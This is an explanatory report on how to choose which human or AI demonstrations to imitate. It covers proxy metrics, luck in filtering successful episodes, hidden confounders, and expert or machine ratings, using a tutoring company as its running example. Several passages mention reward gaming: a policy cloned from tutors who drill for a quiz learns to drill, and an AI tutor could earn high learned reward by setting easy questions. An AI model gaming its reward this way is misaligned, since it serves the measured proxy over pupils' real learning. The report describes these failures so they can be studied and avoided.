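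Neither method works in its basic form if the short-term and long-term results come from the same pupils, because a tutor who happens to get an able group will do well on both. Suppose tutors' effects on the quiz and the exam are unrelated, both tests are equally noisy, and the unexplained parts of a pupil's two scores have a correlation of 0.8. With 25 pupils per tutor, tutors' average quiz and exam results would still have a correlation of about 0.25. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem in platform experiments and suggest splitting the sample. The company could take quiz results from half of each tutor's pupils and exam results from the other half, so that luck with particular pupils no longer affects both.

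### Scores that go out of date

Tutors change over time, so their students' exam results are a better guide to sessions from the same year than to later ones. This becomes a problem when the company uses old scores to choose new recordings.

Suppose the lasting part of a tutor's effect drifts, with a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next. The best weights for the last three years' results are then 0.29, 0.20 and 0.15, starting with the most recent year. Weighted this way, the results have a correlation of 0.73 with how well the tutor teaches this year, compared with 0.86 if skill never changed. They predict this year's teaching only slightly better than one year of results from this year's sessions would. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff's value-added forecasts allow for drift in a similar way.

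The link between a proxy and the final outcome can also change over time. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index built on past notification experiments can stop working as notifications change, and that applying it to a different kind of change, such as a new ranking of content, could be very misleading. A tutoring company should re-estimate its index whenever new exam results arrive, and be wary of using an index built on maths tutors to choose English tutors.

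### Working to the proxy

An early metric can also stop predicting the final outcome when people try to raise the metric itself. A participant in the workshop gave an example of what the group called "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, users who were active after 7 days were also more active after 60. A team that wants a good result could send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but for a reason unrelated to why it used to predict activity on day 60.

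Teachers can do much the same by drilling pupils for a test. Suppose the December quiz perfectly predicts tutors' effects on the exam until the company announces a bonus for the best quiz results. Tutors then start drilling, which raises quiz scores but not exam scores. If the gains from drilling have an SD of 0.20 across tutors and are unrelated to skill, the correlation between quiz effects and exam effects falls from 1 to 0.6. The quiz is now a worse guide than one year of exam results. The top 20 tutors appear to be worth 0.44, of which 0.28 is drilling and 0.16 is teaching.

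A badly aimed bonus wastes money, but the problem is worse if the company also wants to imitate its tutors, because the drilling is in the recordings and a policy cloned from the top 20 would learn to drill. Tutors who drill more also have less time to teach, so good tutors' sessions may get worse.

Using several measures makes gaming harder. Athey and colleagues compare teaching to the test with a clickbait advert, which gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Someone who also measures time spent on the seller's website is less likely to mistake the advert for a success than someone who counts only clicks. The company could similarly add an oral test or a quiz that tutors haven't seen. Recordings made before the bonus don't have this problem. For later ones, the company should keep comparing quiz results with exam results as they arrive, including for tutors it didn't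 choose, because a growing gap between the two is the clearest sign that tutors are teaching to the quiz.

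## Why copying successful episodes can copy luck

The methods so far are ways to choose which people to imitate. A company can also choose single episodes that ended well, whoever recorded them. Developers of language models do this when they sample several answers to a question and train on the correct ones. Luck affects this choice more, because each episode has only one outcome, whereas averaging a tutor's results over 25 pupils cancels some of the luck.

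### A stricter filter and a worse policy

Suppose demonstrators choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.5. The company has 100 episodes of each, and ten of the gambles gave the reward of 5.

| Episodes kept | Gambles | Safe | Average payoff in the recordings | Average payoff of the cloned policy |
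|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All that paid anything | 10 | 100 | 1.36 | 0.95 |
| Best 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Best 20 | 10 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Best 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

A mild filter helps because it removes the losing gambles. A stricter filter makes the policy worse, even though the recordings it keeps look better, because more of them are gambles that won. The best ten episodes are all gambles, so a policy cloned from them always gambles and averages 0.5. More data doesn't help, since the best 100 of 2,000 episodes would also all be gambles.

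A tutor could guess which topics the exam will cover and teach only those. When the guess is right, the pupils' results are among the best in the company. A policy that copied those sessions would learn to guess, but its guesses would be right less often than the ones it copied.

### Which outcomes a policy can reliably reproduce

Filtering is a simple form of outcome-conditioned imitation, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and how the episode ended. The user then specifies a good ending, and the policy takes the actions that usually came before such endings. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer (2021), conditions on the total reward.

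*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how copying successful episodes fails when outcomes depend on chance. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If demonstrators take both equally often, a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 are gambles. A policy asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

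They proved that a policy can reliably achieve an outcome z only if, in the recordings,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t and the a's are the actions so far. In other words, knowing how an episode ended must not change the odds of what followed each action. A payoff of 5 fails this test, because the gamble succeeds one time in ten across all the recordings but every time among those that paid 5. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a larger network wouldn't solve the problem either.

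Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. One network is trained to sort episodes into groups that help predict the demonstrator's actions but not how the environment responded. Another estimates each group's average return, and the policy learns to predict actions from the situation and that average. In the first example, the groups would be safe episodes, with an average return of 1, and gambles, with an average of 0.5, so a policy asked for a return of 1 would always play safe.

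Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Agents conditioned on the return won 57% of games at best, while agents trained with ESPER won 81%. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not improve the return-conditioned agents' results.

ESPER needs a good model of how the environment responds, which in tutoring means predicting what pupils say next. A company could do something similar to ESPER by hand if it grouped sessions by teaching method and compared each group's average exam results. Value-added estimates pool results in the same way, but by teacher instead of by method.

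### Demonstrators with different aims

Imitating successes can also make a policy worse when the demonstrators were pursuing different goals. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, studied methods that label each recorded action with whatever it later achieved, even if the demonstrator was aiming at something else. They showed that this amounts to two steps:

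$$\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_e \beta(a\mid s,e)\,p(e\mid s), \qquad \pi(a\mid s,e)\propto Q(s,a,e)\,\beta(a\mid s)$$

Here β(a|s,e) is how often demonstrators pursuing goal e take action a in situation s, p(e|s) is how often demonstrators in that situation are pursuing goal e, and Q measures how likely the action is to achieve that goal. The averaging step blends everyone's behaviour, and the reweighting step favours actions that lead to the goal. Reweighting always helps, but averaging can reduce performance by more than reweighting restores.

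Suppose half the tutors are preparing pupils for the exam and half for a maths competition, and all the pupils sit the exam. Practice questions lead to a pass 60% of the time and open-ended problems 40% of the time. The exam tutors use practice questions in 90% of their sessions, so 58% of their pupils pass. The competition tutors use open-ended problems in 90% of theirs. Across all tutors the two methods are equally common, but 60% of the sessions whose pupils passed used practice questions. If a policy were cloned from those sessions, 52% of its pupils would pass. That is better than the 50% average across all tutors but worse than the exam tutors' 58%.

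The change that Eysenbach and colleagues propose is to train a second policy, π<sub>N</sub>, on everyone's recordings and use it to cancel the averaging:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s,e)\propto \beta(a\mid s,e)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s,e)}{\pi_N(a\mid s)}$$

In the example, the ratio is 1.2 for practice questions and 0.8 for open-ended problems. Applying these ratios to the exam tutors' own habits raises their use of practice questions from 90% to 93%, and the pass rate to just under 59%. For a full guarantee over repeated rounds, the method must also avoid using an episode recorded for one goal as an example of another, unless demonstrators would have acted in much the same way under either goal. Eysenbach and colleagues left this step out of their experiments without apparent harm.

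On standard goal-reaching tasks, the correction made almost no difference, with a median gain of 3%. The gain was 149% when the data was skewed towards certain actions and 62% when it was skewed towards certain goals. A company with only one goal can avoid the problem by using only recordings of people who were pursuing that goal.

### When imitating success is safe

Despite these results, filtering by outcome is common and often works. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why. If success is yes-or-no and is what the developer really wants, a policy that exactly imitates the successful episodes can't do worse than the demonstrators did on average.

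The same holds for graded payoffs if the company keeps each episode with a probability proportional to its payoff. In the gambling example, it would keep all ten winning gambles and about 20 of the 100 safe episodes. The cloned policy would gamble a third of the time and earn 0.83 on average, compared with 0.75 without a filter. Some luck remains in the data, but each action counts in proportion to its average payoff.

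Russo also shows how large the gain is. For a single decision,

$$\text{relative improvement} = \left(\frac{\text{SD of success rates across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

In the example, a safe episode has a 0.2 chance of being kept and a gamble has a 0.1 chance. The mean is 0.15 and the SD is 0.05, so the improvement is (0.05/0.15)², or one ninth. Imitating successes barely helps when actions have similar success rates. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it closes only 1% of the gap between the demonstrators' success rate and that of the better action.

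Paster and colleagues asked whether a policy delivers the outcome someone requests, while Russo asks only whether it beats the people it copies, so their results don't contradict each other. Both agree that a very high cut-off is dangerous. In Russo's simulation of 100 options, moderately high cut-offs did better than keeping episodes in proportion to payoff, but the highest ones favoured volatile options and did worse than no selection. The table above shows the same pattern.

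Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, turned the ratio of two policies into an adjustable control. They train one network to imitate both the good actions and all actions, then choose actions in proportion to

$$\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\text{good})}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary imitation of the good actions, and a larger w exaggerates how they differ from the rest. If the company had kept episodes in proportion to payoff, w = 3 would raise the share of safe actions from two thirds to eight ninths and the average payoff to 0.94. The method sometimes doubled success rates in goal-reaching tasks. *PrefPI* (2026) applies the same ratio to pretrained robot policies, using people's preferences as the label.

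A larger w also makes a bad filter more harmful. If the company had kept the best 15 episodes, ten of which were gambles, its policy would average 0.67 with w = 1 and 0.56 with w = 3.

Lucky successes are common enough to matter in training data. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which AI coding agents had produced a working fix, and classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", where a poor process happened to work. *ClawTrack* (2026) therefore keeps a run for training only if the result is correct and an automated grader also scores the process highly. Checking the process may be a better way to choose training runs than checking the outcome. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), agents learned from recorded runs how to train other models. Selecting runs by behaviour alone gave an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for selecting by outcome alone,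 though selecting by outcome improved slightly more of the test settings (8 of 12, against 7).

### Easy cases crowd out hard ones

A good result may also come from an easy case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return in a game may reflect a weak opponent. When the cases are people, the easy ones are those who would have done well anyway.

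Suppose half of the company's 5,000 pupils average 0.7 SD above the mean on the exam and the other half average 0.7 SD below it, with an SD of 0.6 within each half. If the company keeps the recordings of the 500 pupils with the best results, only about two of those pupils will come from the weaker half. Even if every tutor is equally good and luck plays no part in the remaining variation, the AI tutor will have almost no examples of how to teach a struggling pupil.

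Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, describe the problem with a car that earns more the sooner it reaches its goal. A perfect drive from far away earns less than a mediocre one from next door, so a filter on return discards it. They instead compare each episode with the best return from nearby starting points:

$$w(\xi)=\exp\left(-\frac{(\eta_\xi-f(s_0))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

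where η<sub>ξ</sub> is the return of episode ξ, f(s<sub>0</sub>) is the best return among episodes that started near s<sub>0</sub>, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A perfect drive gets a weight of 1 wherever it starts.

Cao and Sadigh tested this on a simulated driving task and a simple robot arm, using sets of 1,000 demonstrations that included some from agents with different physical abilities. Weighting demonstrations by raw return worked about as badly as ignoring returns, which they attribute to policies that failed from the harder starts. The relative score did much better on both tasks.

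When chance affects returns, their score can reward luck, because it compares each episode with the best return nearby, which may be the luckiest. In the gambling example, f would be 5, so winning gambles would get a weight of 1 and safe episodes much less. A company with noisy outcomes should instead compare each result with the average for similar cases, as value-added does. This adjusts for where each episode started without using the luckiest result as the standard.

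Training language models only on correct answers has the same problem. *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, learned from the correct answers among four attempts at each question. All four were wrong on 31,470 questions, so those questions contributed nothing to the imitation stage. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in one maths set and almost never solved about 18%.

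One solution is to make more attempts at harder problems, but this also produces more lucky answers. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and then 100 more at any that remain unsolved. If a model has a 1% chance per attempt of reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one such answer.

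### Demonstrators who know something the learner doesn't

Even when luck and an easy start played no part in a good result, it may have depended on information missing from the recording. Suppose pupils who get fractions wrong have one of two equally common misconceptions. Some tutors know from the pupil's file which one it is, so they go straight to the right explanation, and all their pupils recover. Tutors without the file begin with a diagnostic question, and 90% of their pupils recover.

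If the recordings don't include the file, a policy cloned from the tutors who had it gives each explanation half the time and helps 50% of pupils, while a policy cloned from the other tutors learns to ask and helps 90%. A company that selects recordings by the tutors' results would therefore choose the ones that produce the worse policy.

The same gap appears when one AI model teaches another. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) considers a teacher model that is given the relevant part of an image. The teacher never needs to inspect the image, so a student without that part can't learn the inspection step from it. *PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the task is to produce ten identical bits. The teacher is given one bit in advance, repeats it and always succeeds. The student can't see that bit, so the teacher's choice looks random to it. It keeps guessing each bit and succeeds 0.2% of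 the time.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) explains why even a policy with a memory often fails to work out information that only the demonstrators had. Human drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down, so in the recordings fast driving is evidence of a dry road. A cloned policy that starts off fast may then infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

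In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact. Ordinary cloning with a memory implicitly estimates it as

$$P(\theta\mid\text{history})\propto P(\theta)\prod_{k} P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,\theta)\;P_{\text{expert}}(a_k\mid s_k,\theta)$$

The last factor is the probability that an expert who knows θ would take the recorded action. The correct estimate of θ includes this factor when the expert is acting. When the policy is acting, its choices carry no information about θ, so the correct estimate omits the factor and uses only the environment's responses.

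Vuorio and colleagues illustrate this with five slot machines, one of which pays three quarters of the time and the others a quarter. An expert who knows the good machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a cloned policy tries a machine at random and it doesn't pay. The true chance that this is the good machine is 8%, but the cloned policy acts as if it were 33%, because an expert would probably have chosen the good one. If the machine pays, the true chance is 43%, but the policy acts as if it were 82%. The policy therefore tends to keep playing whatever it tried first.

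The solution is to learn about θ from the policy's own trial runs. Since the policy's actions don't depend on θ, a network trained on these runs learns to infer θ only from how the environment responds. This network then estimates what the expert knew in each expert recording, and a second network learns to predict the expert's action from the situation and that estimate. When the policy is used, it updates its estimate after each response from the environment.

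With the slot machines, this method came close to the best possible imitation, while ordinary cloning did much worse. Vuorio and colleagues also tried three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped without the learner knowing. Their method clearly beat ordinary cloning on all three tasks and matched DAgger on two. DAgger is an older method in which the expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached.

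Both methods have requirements that a tutoring company may not want to meet. DAgger needs tutors to comment on the AI tutor's sessions, and the other method needs an unfinished AI tutor to practise on pupils, or on good simulations of them. Vuorio and colleagues also assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, which is more plausible for a long-standing misconception than for a pupil's mood.

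Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, point out that some hidden influences are unknown to the expert too. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasonal demand that is missing from the data, while fluctuating costs that the staff can't see also affect the recorded prices. A policy should try to infer the demand but ignore the effect of the costs. Their method does this without trial runs by using the earlier part of each episode as an instrumental variable. It assumes that the disturbances die out after a known number of steps.

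### Choosing demonstrators who know less

A company that is collecting new recordings can instead limit what the demonstrators see. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people steered a robot arm to fit pegs into holes. Some saw the full camera picture, and others saw it with the shape of the hole masked, so they had to feel their way in. Both groups always succeeded, but the second group took longer. All the recordings kept the full picture.

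| Peg shape | Policy cloned from full view | Policy cloned from masked view |
|---|---|---|
| Square (in training) | 71% | 96% |
| Star (in training) | 67% | 96% |
| Plus (new) | 20% | 100% |
| Ellipse (new) | 17% | 96% |

The learner could see the hole, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. People who saw the hole made movements specific to its shape, and two shapes were too few for the learner to work out how the movements should change with shape, whereas feeling for the hole works with any shape. In a maze game, Zisselman and colleagues also trained the full-view policy on enough extra recordings to match the number of steps, and it still did badly on new mazes.

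Hiding too much from people makes their demonstrations worse. With heavy visual noise instead of a mask, people succeeded only 58% of the time, and the policy succeeded 21% of the time on the plus and 54% on the ellipse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar effect with artificial experts in simulated walking tasks, where an expert trained with extra noise in its movements was sometimes better to copy than one trained for the exact conditions of use.

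Withholding a real pupil's file from a tutor could harm the pupil, so the company would do better to try this with simulated pupils. If the finished AI tutor will have the files, no one needs to hide them, and the company should add them to the recordings. If it won't, the company should compare tutors who had the file with each other, not with tutors who didn't, and give more weight to sessions in which the tutor had to find out what was wrong.

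## Expert ratings of how the work was done

An expert can also judge a recording by how well the demonstrator did the work, without knowing the outcome. Experienced tutors could rate the company's autumn sessions by Christmas, months before the exam. Their ratings would also avoid some of the luck in exam results, because a rater can see when a tutor covers only a few topics in the hope that they will be on the exam.

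Such ratings help only if they predict the outcome the company cares about. The best-known test of this comes from surgery, where surgeons can film their operations and complications usually appear within weeks.

### Surgeons rated by their colleagues

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), 20 surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass for weight loss. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose operation they were watching, rated the skill in each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with risk-adjusted outcomes for 10,343 patients.

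| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Ratings of one video per surgeon thus predicted a good deal about hundreds of operations that the raters never saw. But each quarter contains only five surgeons, and the better surgeons may also have had better teams, so the paper calls its findings preliminary.

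Later studies mostly agree, though less strongly than a simple count suggests. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) includes 12 studies that compared video ratings with patients' outcomes, 11 of which reported a positive association. Many of these tested several outcomes, which made it easier to find at least one association. One study of 37,074 patients looked at eight outcomes and found a significant difference only in leaks. Another found that higher ratings on some steps of an operation were associated with more leaks.

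Ratings may also predict some long-term results but not others. The one study that found no positive association looked at weight loss and related illnesses after gastric bypass. The Cancer Letter's *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020) reports considerably better survival among the patients of highly rated surgeons.

Ratings of one kind of work do not always predict outcomes in another. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, ratings of surgeons' gastric bypass operations did not predict complications in another weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy. The complication rate was 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. But in Illinois, ratings of colon surgery predicted complications in the same surgeons' other operations. A company building an AI maths tutor would be safest rating its human tutors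 on their maths tutoring.

If better surgeons get harder cases, this can distort the outcomes that researchers use to check skill ratings. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Wang, Wilder and colleagues, 2024) compared ten surgeons who removed kidney tumours. Each extra rating point was associated with an 8.2 percentage point lower rate of incomplete tumour removal, but a 9.4 point higher rate of prolonged interruption to the kidney's blood supply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best surgeons may get the hardest cases. They adjusted for the tumour's size and complexity, but the complexity score was missing for 181 of the 569 patients.

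The clearest recent case of expert ratings failing to predict outcomes is *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026), which covered 164 complex robotic operations. The title is stronger than the evidence. Scores could run from 5 to 25 but had a standard deviation of only 0.86, so there was little variation to relate to outcomes. The analysis also controlled for the length of the operation. If skilled surgeons cause fewer complications partly because they work faster, that adjustment removes some of the benefit of skill from the estimate. The result for one extra point is compatible with anything from 19% lower to 84% higher odds of a complication.

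*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter replying to Birkmeyer and colleagues' paper of the same title, pointed out that gastric bypass has a fairly standard technique and that the finding may not hold where technique varies more. Technique surely varies more in teaching than in gastric bypass.

### Ratings of classroom teaching

Lesson ratings predict teachers' value-added, but weakly. *The content, predictive power, and potential bias* (Gill, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) examined five widely used scoring guides. After correcting for noise in value-added, it found correlations ranging from 0.13 for the teacher's handling of the content to 0.28 for classroom management. *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings* (Delgado and Sartain, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.22 in Chicago between value-added and ratings by principals and their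 assistants.

If the ratings tutors received had a correlation of 0.28 with their true effects, the 20 tutors with the highest ratings would have an average true effect of 1.755 × 0.15 × 0.28 = 0.07. Selecting 20 tutors by one year of exam results would give an average of 0.18. Once the company has those results, adding the ratings would raise that average by less than 0.005, even if the errors in the ratings and the results were unrelated. Ratings are therefore most useful before the results arrive, or for judging single sessions, which can't be done with exam results.

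Even 0.28 may be too high for tutoring, since a tutor with one pupil has no classroom to manage. But raters may notice things that matter and that the test doesn't measure, so a low correlation with value-added doesn't prove that they misjudge teaching.

Part of the weakness comes from noise in the ratings. *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Guarino and Stacy, 2012) describes classroom scores as having somewhat low reliability, which improves when several observations are combined. *Examining Teacher Effectiveness Using Classroom Observation Scores* (Garrett and Steinberg, 2015) found that scores were only modestly stable from one year to the next, which limits how well they can identify effective teachers. Raters also tend to give similar scores, and in the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) experiment most lesson scores fell in the middle of the scale.

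Raters may disagree about the same session, and a tutor's sessions also differ from one another. If m is the number of sessions and k the number of raters who watch each one, the reliability of a tutor's average rating is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_s^2/m + \sigma_d^2/(mk)}$$

where σ<sub>t</sub> is the SD of lasting differences between tutors, σ<sub>s</sub> the SD between sessions by the same tutor, and σ<sub>d</sub> the SD of disagreement between raters. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 points. One rater watching one session gives a reliability of 0.24. Ten raters watching the same session give 0.45, but ten raters who each watch a different session give 0.75 for the same amount of work. Birkmeyer and colleagues' design was of the less efficient kind, with many raters for one video. It averaged out the raters' disagreements but couldn't correct for a surgeon who had sent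 in an unusually good operation.

### Stronger pupils, higher ratings

The sorting that the company hoped to avoid can also distort raters' scores. Delgado and Sartain studied ratings of 10,934 Chicago teachers over five school years. Among teachers whose classes were in the bottom quarter for earlier test scores, 40% had ratings in the bottom quarter and 11% in the top quarter.

This might only mean that weaker teachers get weaker classes, so they compared each teacher's ratings across years at the same school. A teacher's rating was 0.07 SD higher when the class was 1 SD stronger, judged by earlier scores, grades, attendance and behaviour. A comparison across teachers, adjusted only for the year and the pupils' demographics, had given 0.17 SD. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between teachers and between schools.

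Random assignment in the MET project also gives mixed evidence on whether pupils affect their teachers' ratings. According to eSchool News (2016), Steinberg and Garrett found that teachers with higher-achieving pupils got higher ratings for communicating with pupils and engaging them, which depend on how the pupils respond. Ratings of questioning technique were largely unrelated to pupils' achievement. Gill and colleagues found that lower-achieving pupils reduced ratings in English lessons under one of three scoring guides, but found little sign of this in maths. In the experiment with 66 maths teachers described earlier, ratings from ordinary classes predicted ratings after random assignment without bias.

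Researchers don't agree on why the effect occurs. *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*, a conference paper, concludes that lower ratings in classes with many low-performing pupils are unlikely to reflect real differences in teacher quality. Delgado and Sartain accept that people may actually teach worse when a class is difficult. But they also found slightly higher ratings for planning and professional responsibilities, which mostly happen outside the lesson, so a good impression of the class may be affecting the whole assessment.

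The reason for a low rating matters to someone choosing recordings. If a tutor taught badly because the pupil was disruptive, the rating is unfair to the tutor but correct about the session, and the company shouldn't have its AI imitate that session. If the rater was put off by the pupil's wrong answers, the rating is wrong about both the tutor and the session.

An effect of 0.07 would account for only about half a percent of the variance in ratings, far less than noise does, but it can still matter for particular groups. Delgado and Sartain calculate that adjusting for the make-up of classes would raise Black teachers' average rank by about 8 percentile points relative to other teachers. The tutoring company can make a similar adjustment using entry scores, or give more weight to the parts of the rating that depend least on the pupil.

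### Confidence labels and comparisons

The company could use ratings just to pick tutors or sessions, although a session that raters admire won't necessarily produce a better policy. It could also build the ratings into training. One early approach used confidence labels, in which an expert estimates how likely it is that a skilled person produced a given demonstration or action. In the simplest version, the label c multiplies each action's contribution to the cloning loss:

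$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\; c(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In the fractions example, 60% of tutors gave the answer and 40% asked how the pupil had reached theirs. If a rater labels these actions 0.2 and 0.8, their weights become 0.12 and 0.32, and the policy asks 73% of the time. If another rater also prefers asking but labels the actions 0.6 and 0.9, the policy asks only half the time. The method therefore depends on exact numbers that people find hard to give.

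Comparisons are easier. A rater watches two sessions and says which was better, and the standard Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a reward:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A)=\sum_{(s,a)\in A} r(s,a)$$

A network r gives each action a score, and R is the total for the session. If session A's total is 1 higher than session B's, raters should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The company can then rank its recordings by R, or use reinforcement learning to train a policy to get high scores, which may allow it to outperform the best demonstrator.

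A learned reward also reflects whatever else influenced the raters. If they preferred sessions in which the pupil answered correctly, the AI tutor could get a high reward by setting easy questions. Asking raters to compare only sessions whose pupils had similar entry scores would reduce this problem.

Raters also struggle when two sessions are about equally good. In 2023, Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, worked out what a learner can do if raters are right only when quality differs widely. They assume that a share α of the recordings comes from experts and the rest from non-experts. When a pair contains one of each, the rater puts the expert's recording in a "better" pile and the other in a "worse" pile. When both come from the same group, the rater sorts them at random. The experts' behaviour is then

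$$p_E = \frac{1+\alpha}{2\alpha}\,p_+ - \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\,p_-$$

where p<sub>+</sub> and p<sub>−</sub> are how often each action occurs, in a given situation, in the better and worse piles.

Suppose 20% of sessions come from experts, who ask a diagnostic question 90% of the time, while the other tutors ask one 30% of the time. Experts supply 36% of the sessions in the better pile, so a policy cloned from that pile would ask 51.6% of the time. A policy cloned from the worse pile would ask 32.4% of the time. The formula gives 3 × 0.516 − 2 × 0.324 = 0.90, which is the experts' rate.

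The subtraction magnifies any sampling error, and the result depends on α. If the company believed 30% of the sessions came from experts, it would get 74%. Cai and colleagues also give a way to estimate α from the two piles, and their methods beat standard and preference-based imitation on simulated control tasks. But real tutors don't divide neatly into experts and non-experts, so the correction would be only approximate.

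### Training on written critiques

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short text to every recorded action, describing how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good, and how the robot should move. This text can include what was wrong with an action, which a score or a ranking can't show.

Their method starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. A small language model, the captioner, learns from all of them to predict the critique from the situation and the action. The captioner then stays fixed while a policy learns from the expert demonstrations with the loss

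$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \ell(\hat a) - \ell(a_E)\big)$$

Here ℓ(a<sub>E</sub>) is the captioner's average error in predicting the expert's critique given the expert's action, ℓ(â) is its error given the policy's action, and λ sets how much the critiques count. If a tutor's critique read "good question, let the pupil explain", a policy that gave the answer away would make that text less likely and be penalized. The weaker demonstrations only help the captioner learn what bad actions look like, and the policy never copies them.

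Yang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, mostly with robot arms or hands. It improved on plain cloning in all eight, but by more than 4 percentage points in only three. An older method that selects useful recordings without critiques did better than it on three of the eight. The table shows success rates on Box-close, the task of putting a lid on a box, where critiques improved plain cloning most.

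| Extra training signal | Added to plain cloning | Added to a diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| Critiques reduced to one score | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Critiques reduced to categories | 82.0% | 66.8% |
| Full critiques | 80.4% | 69.2% |
| Critiques shuffled between actions | 55.6% | 62.4% |
| Critiques by o4-mini | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Critiques by o4-mini, larger captioner | 61.6% | 71.2% |

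Results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. For plain cloning on this task, the benefit seems to come from judging progress, quality and direction separately, since categories worked about as well as sentences. On some other tasks, such as hammering a nail, full sentences did much better.

When there was no separate expert set, Yang and colleagues also used the critiques as a filter, keeping only stretches in which several actions in a row had a positive label. In a block-sweeping task, requiring ten in a row instead of two raised the experts' share of the data from 23% to 84%, and the success rate of plain cloning from 53% to 95%. Unlike a strict filter on payoffs, this one uses the label on each action, so it doesn't favour lucky results as long as the labels are accurate.

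Accurate labels were easy to get here because a program chose each phrase using rules based on measurements such as the distance to an object. No such rules exist for judging a tutor's reply, so a tutoring company would need people or a language model to write the critiques.

### Ratings by machine

The results with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, are a reason to check a language model's work before using it. Its critiques agreed with the rule-based ones 52% of the time on progress, 46% on the quality of the action and only 19% on how to move. With the small captioner, o4-mini's critiques were no more useful than shuffled ones. Newer models may well do better, and judging a tutoring transcript doesn't require the spatial reasoning that o4-mini lacked.

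Agreement with human raters is also a limited test. Grüter and colleagues describe two neural networks that rated surgical videos. One sorted clips into three skill groups with 75% accuracy, and the other distinguished good work from poor with 87% accuracy. Both figures measure agreement with human judgement, not patient outcomes. A system trained to match human raters will also learn to favour tutors with strong pupils if the raters did.

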